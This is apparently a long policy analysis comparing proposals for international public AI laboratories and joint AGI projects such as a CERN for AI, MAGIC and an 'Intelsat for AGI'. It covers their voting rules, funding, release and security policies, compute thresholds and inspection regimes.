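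Votes on the governing board would partly reflect each state's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties. Companies could advise but not vote. The blueprint leaves the exact numbers to negotiation. Suppose 30 states shared half the votes equally and divided the rest by contribution. A state that paid a fifth of the budget would have about 12 percent of the votes. If publishing a dangerous model required two thirds of the votes, three such states could block it together, but one could not block it alone. Each of Urenco's partners has a veto, which is a stronger check, but giving every state a veto would let any one government paralyse the laboratory.

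The proposed legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of one of its founding treaties. EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN took almost four and a half years to go from a proposal to a ratified treaty, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, an informal blog post defending the Centre's work. But EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules and had only 36 staff in 2023, well short of its target. An AI laboratory with the same rules would find it hard to hire researchers whom OpenAI or Google also wanted.

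### CAIRNE's treaty centre

Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features. It is backed by a treaty. It takes only public money and is free from direct control by industry or any single government. Each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its council. Its funding is large and stable over decades, its work is concentrated in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own countries.

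Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since likened both the gigafactories and a set of research grants called AI for Science to one, and Hoos and Irgens accuse it of "playing with words". The criticism is fair for the gigafactories, because private investors are to supply most of the money and the sites will serve users with their own aims. EFAI comes closer to a CERN, since a consortium of states is to own it, but most of its announced resources come from companies and its legal form comes from EU law.

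It is less clear that the six features would produce a good AI laboratory. ITER has a treaty, public funding, one main site and members committed for decades, yet it is due to start about 18 years late. Stable funding may also suit AI less well than particle physics, where CERN had no competitor.

CERN's rules would also be awkward to copy because its Convention requires publication and can be amended only if every member state accepts the change. An AI centre with the same clause would have to keep publishing its models even if they became dangerous, unless all its members agreed to stop. Hoos and Irgens don't say what their centre would publish or what its budget would be. Science|Business reported, however, that the confederation, under the acronym CLAIRE, and a robotics association once asked for 100 billion euros over six years. That is about 17 billion a year, 50% more than the Centre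 for Future Generations wants.

### Airbus and conditions on public computing

Public AI's laboratory would serve "the rest of the world", including Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea as well as Europe. These countries already spend billions on their own AI programmes, but the plan's premise is that separate national efforts are too small. European governments faced a similar situation in the 1960s, when no single European manufacturer could compete with Boeing.

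Airbus is a better precedent than CERN for catching up with established companies, and several governments were involved in it. But Airbus took more than thirty years to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries, and an aircraft design can sell for decades, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Airbus also sells its aircraft and doesn't publish the designs, so it offers little evidence about whether a public laboratory could give its results away and still attract industrial partners.

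Governments can also obtain open models without founding a laboratory, by attaching conditions to public computing time. The EUROPA consortium must publish the model it builds with its allowance on EuroHPC's machines, whereas a start-up that trains a model in a gigafactory doesn't have to publish it. EUROPA's allowance is worth about 24 million euros at 2 euros per GPU-hour, so a company that expected to earn more than that by keeping its model closed would do better to rent computers elsewhere. Computing time offered on this condition will therefore mainly attract universities, non-profits and companies that make their money from something other than the model.

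A public funder could ask for less, such as publication after a year or access for outside testers. More companies would accept these terms, but the public would get less, and Celera's case suggests that even a short delay holds back research.

### Partners, sites and members

The designs differ most on the role of industry. Petropoulos and colleagues think a public laboratory that ignores companies will produce papers that nobody turns into products. Pataki and Reddel, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, present the institution as important to Europe's economy and security as well as its science. In the blueprint, a company could fund a programme of interest to it and receive part of the intellectual property. Hoos and Irgens would refuse such funding because they think it brings private interests into decisions.

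The Human Genome Project is evidence for publicly funding research whose results should be open, since its two main funders could insist on daily release when companies wanted patents. But a laboratory without industrial partners would have to persuade governments to pay for everything, and would know less about what hospitals or manufacturers need. As a compromise, a public laboratory could accept computing time and staff from companies without giving them exclusive rights to basic research.

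Supporters also disagree about location. The EU's chief scientific advisers proposed a distributed institute, called EDIRAS, to help scientists use AI. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts it with the Centre for Future Generations' more centralised plan. The Centre argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind succeeded by putting leading researchers and large computers together. Its blueprint places sensitive work at a central site and the rest at partner institutions elsewhere, partly so that more countries would receive funding. Training a frontier model requires closely connected chips, whereas testing models or collecting medical data can happen in many places. The right number of sites therefore depends on which kind of work gets most of the budget.

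A wider membership would bring more money and talent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which Hoos and 28 others signed, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", its term for capable countries other than the United States and China. It puts American computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that of the other G7 members at 79,000. Even if those six countries had pooled all their capacity, they would have had only about 7 percent of what the United States had. Adding members also means more governments to consult and more staff to vet. To deal with this, the Centre for Future Generations proposes partial members, who could join low-security work but would have no vote and no access to the most sensitive models. Partial members might get little for their money if those models turned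 out to be the most important.

### Falling behind the companies

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new public laboratory would be two to three generations behind the companies unless they paused. The essay doesn't define a generation, but if it is a step like the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months, the laboratory would trail by 17 to 26 months. The best open-weight models trailed by only about four to seven months in 2026, so a public model that far behind would add no general ability beyond that of models people could already download.

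Abecassis and colleagues argue that the countries outside the two leading powers have more resources than they seem to. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from these countries or work in them now, and they think an inspiring project with good salaries could bring many home. The count is a generous estimate of who could be recruited, because it includes people who have spent decades in California and may not want to leave. Citations are also an imperfect guide to who can build a large model.

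Their case on computing has already weakened. They expected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the Commission won't choose the winners until early that year, and the smallest gigafactory would have 25,000 chips. Abecassis and colleagues project that the price of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. At those prices, the €25 billion in the Centre for Future Generations' plan could pay for a leading cluster in 2028, but not another soon afterwards.

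Supporters also point to DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with less money than its American rivals. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that its success shows newer training methods have made a developer's budget less decisive. But another paper from the Centre for Future Generations says that DeepSeek's efficiency still relied on infrastructure worth billions of dollars. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a latecomer can catch up, but weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply.

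Governments could instead use other people's open models, which would be cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues think this is risky, since a licence may forbid military use and security agencies may stop the release of dangerous models. Releases of the leading Chinese models had not been stopped by August 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay, but nobody outside China can guarantee that they won't be. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that following the leaders is expensive, because the leaders earn the revenue that pays for their next model while followers need continual subsidies. By the same reasoning, a public laboratory that tried and failed to reach the frontier would need continual subsidies too.

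A country might still sensibly pay for a laboratory that stays a year behind the frontier, as insurance that it will have trained staff and a usable model if foreign supplies stop. But insurance is worth buying only at a reasonable price. Such a plan would need less than 30 billion euros, and its stated goal would have to be more modest than reaching the frontier.

### Reliability, science and neglected uses

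Proponents' best reply may be that a public laboratory can be valuable without leading the field. Abecassis and colleagues argue that banks, hospitals and other demanding customers need AI they can control and rely on, which companies have not yet provided. Countries with strong data protection and courts would have an advantage in selling it. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a Deloitte finding that organisations which trust AI are 26 percent more likely to adopt it. This doesn't prove that trust increases adoption, since using AI may lead organisations to trust it.

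Companies also want reliable models, and they have far more money to build them. The economic case for a public laboratory is stronger for shared methods that are hard to charge for, such as mathematical limits on what a model can do or tools for checking whether a model's written reasoning is what led to its answer. Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest specialised work, such as models that predict the properties of new materials, robots for laboratory tests, and a medical dataset that protects patients' identities. They cite AlphaFold to show how much a specialised system can achieve, though a company developed it.

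Much of this work could start with a downloaded model. A team that studies how models reason can examine the internals of GLM-5.3 without paying for any training, and a shared medical dataset depends more on law and hospital records than on GPUs. Researchers need access to strong models because some methods that work on a small model fail on a larger one, but they don't have to build those models themselves. This reply to the first objection therefore weakens the case for the large budget. If the institution concentrates on neglected problems, governments should ask how much computing each programme needs, and many programmes will need little.

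The blueprint argues against that conclusion because general-purpose models are taking over tasks that once needed specialised ones. If a general model soon does materials science better than a model built for it, a laboratory without a general model will fall behind in its own speciality. This argument depends largely on how far the trend goes, and the quarter of resources reserved for basic research looks like a hedge against being wrong about it.

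### Adding a competitor

In the basic race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are generally less cautious when there are more competitors. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and enmity and the importance of capability both equal 1, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, while adding a sixth raises it only from 80 to 83 percent. Under these assumptions, one more laboratory adds little risk to a field that is already crowded.

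A public laboratory that can't win adds little to the race between developers. Companies have no reason to skimp on safety because of a rival two generations behind, so people who expect a public laboratory to trail badly can't also blame it for making the race much worse. The danger is greater if the laboratory gets close, because a developer that is somewhat behind may gamble on technology it barely understands, as in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. A laboratory whose founders promise to "track or even surpass" the frontier, as Abecassis and colleagues do, will be under pressure to keep that promise.

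Petropoulos and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. Their laboratory would publish its safety rules, let independent experts audit how it applied them, and set an example for companies. A body that doesn't depend on sales could be more careful. But the Human Genome Project had no shareholders, and Waterston and others on it still felt they had no time to collect more samples because Celera was ahead.

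*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that AI safety suffers from a lack of enforcement and political will rather than a lack of research. Instead of a shared laboratory, it recommends a treaty that sets red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the IAEA. It claims that nuclear controls developed in this order, but the IAEA opened in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The essay's two other examples are the EU's AI Act and the agreements to protect the ozone layer. Governments did strengthen the ozone controls in stages after a first general treaty.

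The two approaches are partly compatible. An inspectorate needs ways to verify how people use AI chips, and the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would work on tamper-resistant hardware for that purpose. But the two approaches still compete for ministers' attention. A laboratory is the easier choice, whether or not it does more for safety, because a government can announce one without asking any company to stop anything.

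### Security rules and open results

Of the three designs, only the one from the Centre for Future Generations includes a way to handle the conflict between openness and dual use. The laboratory would publish its models at first. When a model was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to selected firms in return for funding. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights to itself and charge customers to use the model on its own machines.

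However, these restrictions would apply to the laboratory's best models. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating in September 2026, so a public model that matched it would probably skip the open stage. By the last stage, the laboratory would be selling access to a secret model and might earn more than it spent. Users would see little difference from OpenAI, although the laboratory would still answer to governments rather than investors.

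The middle stage also looks less safe than the blueprint suggests. If ten licensed firms each had a 2 percent chance per year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one would lose them would be about 18 percent each year. RAND advised keeping few copies and giving few people access. Letting the same firms use the model through an API would protect the weights better, but the firms would have less freedom to adapt the model.

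The rules for staff raise a similar problem. Petropoulos and colleagues want a culture in which hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme, but they also want secure teams with very little outside contact. A researcher who discovers something dangerous in an open programme would have to stop discussing it with colleagues in other countries, some of whom may have helped discover it. The problem is worse in CAIRNE's plan, which counts visitors returning home with new skills among its six attractions. Those visitors would also take home any sensitive knowledge they had gained, as A. Q. Khan did from Urenco.

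CERN's founders avoided the dual-use problem by excluding reactors from its research. A public AI laboratory could likewise decline to build models with strong cyber or biological abilities and publish everything else. This would suit a centre for medicine, languages or auditing tools quite well, but would work poorly for a frontier laboratory because a model that is good at repairing software will tend to be good at attacking it.

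Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to decide in advance which model capabilities would trigger tighter security or a change in its governance. That would spare its board from inventing rules in a crisis, but the blueprint doesn't set the thresholds. If governments set them only after the laboratory opened, states that had already paid to join for open models would have to negotiate with states that had paid to join for security.

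## Proposals for a joint project with restricted release

Some proposals keep joint development but give up open release from the start. Most are for projects to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Few governments would want to publish such a system, so these proposals have to specify who may use it. Several would also stop everyone else from building one.

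### The designs

The strictest proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would make MAGIC the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any country could join by signing a treaty, and signatories would make their cloud companies block training runs above a set amount of computing. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones, try to prove them safe, and stop if it could not. Members would share scientific results, such as new medicines, and later the income from AI that does people's jobs. The paper gives no budget or voting rule, and it sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

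They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times that number to train GPT-4. The larger version of the Swiss model Apertus took about six times the limit, so the ban would have stopped a public university project as well as the leading companies. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) repeated the proposal and said it would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Whether the oversight would be democratic depends on the voting rule, which the proposal did not specify.

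Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, would merge the existing companies' efforts gradually. Companies and states would first build data centres secure enough to keep a leading state from stealing a model's weights. Next they would do safety research together and agree on rules for building stronger systems. After that they would pool computing, engineers and trade secrets to build systems well beyond human ability, and finally distribute the results. Pooling their secrets first would give thieves a better target before anyone could protect it.

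The United States would ideally lead Brundage's project. He wants its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to join early, along with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and hopes every country will join eventually. Development outside the project would be legal at first. He has no voting formula but would require wider approval for riskier decisions. He would choose some decision-makers by lot, since a state with its own secret project might vote to slow the joint one. He leaves open how companies would earn money from the results and whether armed forces could use them.

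Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AGI. It is the most detailed of these designs, although Forethought calls it work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development, which Forethought accepts because a long lead would let the project pause later.

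The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity in this "Intelsat for AGI", and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Other states and large companies could buy 23 percent, and the last 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, about twice the number Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4.

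Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. What each ally paid placed it in one of three tiers, which determined how much technology it received and how soon it got its aircraft. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. Governments and private investors would share the cost of the AI project, which would start with a pilot and absorb other frontier projects over time. He ranks it above a private or purely national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he says there is no consensus among researchers.

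Ho and colleagues assess two less demanding institutions, neither of which would ban outside development. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries. An AI Safety Project would give safety researchers computing power and access to models. It would publish its findings, but its members could own anything of commercial value or license it cheaply.

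The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, took up the idea of a joint international laboratory in October 2025. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others had proposed a framework convention on AI there in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites that proposal alongside MAGIC.

| Design | Members | Who pays | Who votes | Outside development | Use and benefits |
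|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Member states | Not specified | Banned above a threshold | Members share vetted results and income |
| Merged frontier project | Companies, the US and its allies, later all states | Members, by pooling resources | No formula | Legal at first | Access in tiers, with commercial rights undecided |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other states and companies | Members, in proportion to equity | States, in proportion to equity | Needs permission above a threshold | Members share profits, and complying non-members get some equity and limited access |
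| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | Governments and investors | Joint decisions under US leadership | Absorbed over time | Shared among allies, perhaps in tiers |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Mainly states, with industry partners | Member states and development programmes | Not specified | Legal | Mainly countries the market neglects |
| AI Safety Project | Governments, laboratories and civil society groups | Joint contributions | Not specified | Legal | Public safety research, with other results for members |

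### Who can act alone

In a weighted vote, the largest member can act alone if its share reaches the required majority. It can block a decision if the other members' shares together fall short of that majority. A member that can act alone can also block.

| Largest member's share of votes | More than half required | Two thirds required | Three quarters required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Neither | Neither | Can block |
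| 40% | Neither | Can block | Can block |
| 52% | Can act alone | Can block | Can block |
| 68% | Can act alone | Can act alone | Can block |

With 52 percent of the vote, the United States could make ordinary decisions in Forethought's project by itself. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would require two thirds, so it would need another 14.7 points. The other founders have 15 points in total, so the United States would need nearly all of their votes unless other states voted with it. If its share fell to 40 percent, as it did in Intelsat, it could no longer make ordinary decisions alone but could still block major ones.

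However, equity held by companies carries no vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on offer, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States' 52 percent would give it about 68 percent of the vote, enough to make major decisions alone. It could also do so at the start, before anyone had bought any of that equity. If the complying non-members had no vote either, the American share of the vote would be 78 percent. Calculating the required majority as a share of all equity, including non-voting equity, would prevent the United States from deciding alone.

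Another safeguard in Forethought's summary requires two thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves this rule out, and without it the allies' influence could depend on who buys shares.

The list of major decisions matters as much as the percentages. It includes choosing the company that builds the AI and setting limits on the AI's goals, but not changing the 10²⁷ threshold, so the United States could apparently raise or lower that by itself.

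The founders would negotiate permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat at this stage. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade over AI if it expects its lead to grow.

### Persuading companies and states

The United States has the most to offer a joint project but needs one least. Forethought argues that it would still gain from sharing costs, attracting foreign researchers and securing its supply of chips. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The other eight founders would owe at least $150 billion of that, or about $19 billion each on average, which would be a large sum for a small country like New Zealand.

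Allies could also apply pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold those machines. Several allies together could threaten to start a rival project. Belfield doubts they could carry this through, because Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence against China. Forethought agrees that many of these threats seem unlikely today but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close. That belief might also persuade the United States to keep the technology to itself.

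Brundage thinks companies might join a joint project because they see it as protection against nationalisation or crippling regulation. To reduce the risk of going first, one company could commit 1 percent of its computing time, a second could match it, and the first could then go to 3 percent. Companies could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have signed. These arrangements suit computing time, which a company can withdraw if its partners cheat, better than trade secrets, which rivals can't unlearn. The companies would probably also need special permission under competition law.

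In Forethought's design, a company could earn money as a contractor or an investor. But a company that did not win the contract could no longer train the largest models, so each leading company would want to know who would win before agreeing to join.

The designs differ most on China. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest the United States and China could launch MAGIC together. Brundage would begin without China but thinks it must join soon. Forethought would invite China as an ordinary member and would keep Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips, off the list of founders so that China is more likely to join. Belfield includes Taiwan but excludes China because he considers the risk of espionage too high. A project without China is easier to agree on, but it can't claim a monopoly, and China might treat it as one side of a race.

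### Checking that nobody builds outside

A ban on training outside the project depends on detecting it. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and cloud companies already measure what their customers use. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. They also propose a register of chips and restrictions on exports to countries that refuse to take part.

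Belfield describes a way to check data centres without reading anyone's work. An auditor sends electronic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds too slowly may be in use for an undeclared training run. Members could also build chips that start a large run only after every party has approved it electronically, which would give each party a veto.

Any fixed threshold becomes obsolete as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, through better methods and cheaper chips. Cheaper chips let more organisations reach the threshold, and better methods let them train equally capable models without reaching it. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁷ calculations today and better methods eventually cut that a hundredfold, it would take 10²⁵, slightly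 less than the EUROPA consortium can do with its allowance on public supercomputers. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time, but each reduction would give inspectors more sites to watch and bring more harmless projects under the ban.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower monopoly. Companies could still train very large models, except to automate AI research or chip design or to produce something like an engineered pathogen. Forethought worries most about automated AI research, because it could make AI advance too fast for governments to respond. Inspectors would test models at intervals during training, and some might work inside the companies. A company would have less reason to cheat, since it could still profit from other uses of AI.

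The narrower rule is easier for industry to accept but harder to apply. Much AI research consists of writing and testing software, which is also one of the main things customers buy AI for. Forethought compares the problem to fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. But courts usually judge fraud after it happens, while an inspector would have to judge a model before it was finished. Someone could also fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one.

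### Secrets and the host country

A shared project has to hide its methods from outsiders and from some of its own members. Hausenloy and colleagues propose dividing scientists into separate groups, keeping the computers off the internet, and forbidding staff to do similar work after they leave. They would also check research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, because a method for making small models safer might also make large ones more powerful.

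Brundage also suggests dividing up knowledge of the project's methods, so that one defector could reveal only part of it. But he wants outsiders to be able to trust the project, and they can't judge methods that are hidden from them. If the divisions made trust impossible, he would give them up and rely on the project's lead in computing. He also thinks that keeping the project's purpose secret would make it look like an attempt to win a race, which might start one.

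The host country could take over the project, so Forethought proposes putting half the computing in the United States and half in other founding states. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founding state would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

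These measures protect stored weights better than weights in use. The chips that run a model have to be able to read it, and Brundage notes that the protected parts of today's chips are too small for a full-sized model. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might therefore get a working copy. The switches could stop further use in that building if they still worked, but they couldn't erase a copy that soldiers or engineers had already removed. Half the project's computing would also be enough to run the model on a large scale. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a neutral host such as Singapore, although a small state might struggle to resist pressure from a large member.

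### Sharing benefits without sharing the model

Money is the safest benefit to share because sharing it reveals no technical knowledge. Forethought's formula would divide the 10 percent for complying countries half equally and half in proportion to population. If the project earned a trillion dollars a year and 150 countries with a combined 6 billion people qualified, a country of 100 million would receive about 1.2 billion dollars, or 12 dollars per person. The United States would receive 520 billion, or about 1,500 dollars per person. Twelve dollars per person a year might not persuade a poorer country to give up its own AI programme, especially if it expected AI to take its workers' jobs.

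Scientific results are the next safest to release. A new cancer drug can be shared with every country without sharing the model used to discover it. Hausenloy and colleagues expect such discoveries to be MAGIC's first products and would check each one before release. But a result can itself be dangerous, as the influenza papers showed.

Access to the model offers the most freedom and the least safety. Brundage would vary access by risk. The project could let people use its best model remotely with a usage limit, offer weaker models on easier terms, put some models in secure data centres abroad, and publish the weights of others. Remote users could still train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, so the project would have to limit the amount of access as well as the kind. Access would also depend on the project's goodwill, which gives a state a reason to prefer a vote in the project's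 decisions over a subscription to its model.

Ho and colleagues doubt that a Frontier AI Collaborative could solve this problem. It might use its models to repair software or detect disinformation around the world, but models strong enough for that would be especially dangerous if stolen. They also question whether access is what poor countries lack. A clinic without reliable electricity or trained staff gains little from a better model, and other kinds of aid might do more. Their AI Safety Project avoids much of the difficulty because it would share methods instead of models. It would still need access to companies' models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Joint appointments could help, and some research, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, requires only API access.

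Some AI abilities are worth sharing even with a rival. Forethought proposes that governments use grants, prizes and purchase commitments to fund AI that forecasts events, analyses policy or finds agreements that benefit both sides. If the United States and China both had a system that was good at finding acceptable treaties, each would benefit from the other having it. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to build their own. But governments could offer these prizes without founding a joint project.

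### Limits and inspection first

Many people would start with an international inspectorate instead. Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested one in 2023, and *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a treaty with binding limits should come before any laboratory. An inspectorate doesn't require rivals to pool their secrets or agree on who should own the most powerful AI. It also avoids putting that AI in one place. Forethought fears that doing so could turn the first successful project into a de facto world government.

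Belfield describes how such a body could grow out of existing ones. National AI safety institutes would test models together and agree on standards, and an international agency would later check that countries applied them, eventually by auditing data centres. Countries that refused would lose access to the best chips. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse imports of AI from countries without certification, just as they can refuse flights from countries that don't meet international aviation standards.

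Inspection standards take years to negotiate, and a model at the frontier when talks began might be widely available by the time they ended. States also fear that inspectors will learn their secrets or miss a rival's cheating. Governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons only after hard negotiations, and they have never agreed on them for biological weapons.

Hausenloy and colleagues object that testing a finished model may come too late, since dangerous abilities can appear during training. This supports earlier inspection, and Belfield proposes that regulators assess large training runs before they start. A stronger objection is that inspection leaves companies to decide how AI develops. An inspector can forbid a dangerous model but can't make anyone build a model for a neglected language or disease. But public grants could pay for much of that work and would cost far less than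 a frontier laboratory.

The two ideas also depend on each other more than their supporters sometimes admit. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI both need inspectors to enforce their limits on outsiders, so inspection would have to work before either could claim a monopoly. A limit only postpones the question of who should build the next generation of models. If governments later decided it was safe to go further, they would have to choose between letting companies resume and doing the work together. Belfield therefore treats an inspectorate and a joint project as parts of the same system.

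### Hassabis's remarks and official steps

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long favoured scientific collaboration on the last steps to AGI. In January 2026 he told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he had hoped the world's best researchers would take those steps together, in something like CERN, with philosophers and economists involved. He said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, but that international cooperation was difficult at present. His support is notable because a joint project would take some control away from his own company, though his support depends on everyone else agreeing and so doesn't commit Google to anything.

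Governments have done less than the proposals would require. The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 covers controls inside each company, not joint development. The closest official step by December was probably the European Future AI Initiative, although it has no agreed release policy and would not restrict anyone else's training runs. Of its seven founding states, only Germany and the Netherlands are on Forethought's list of founders.
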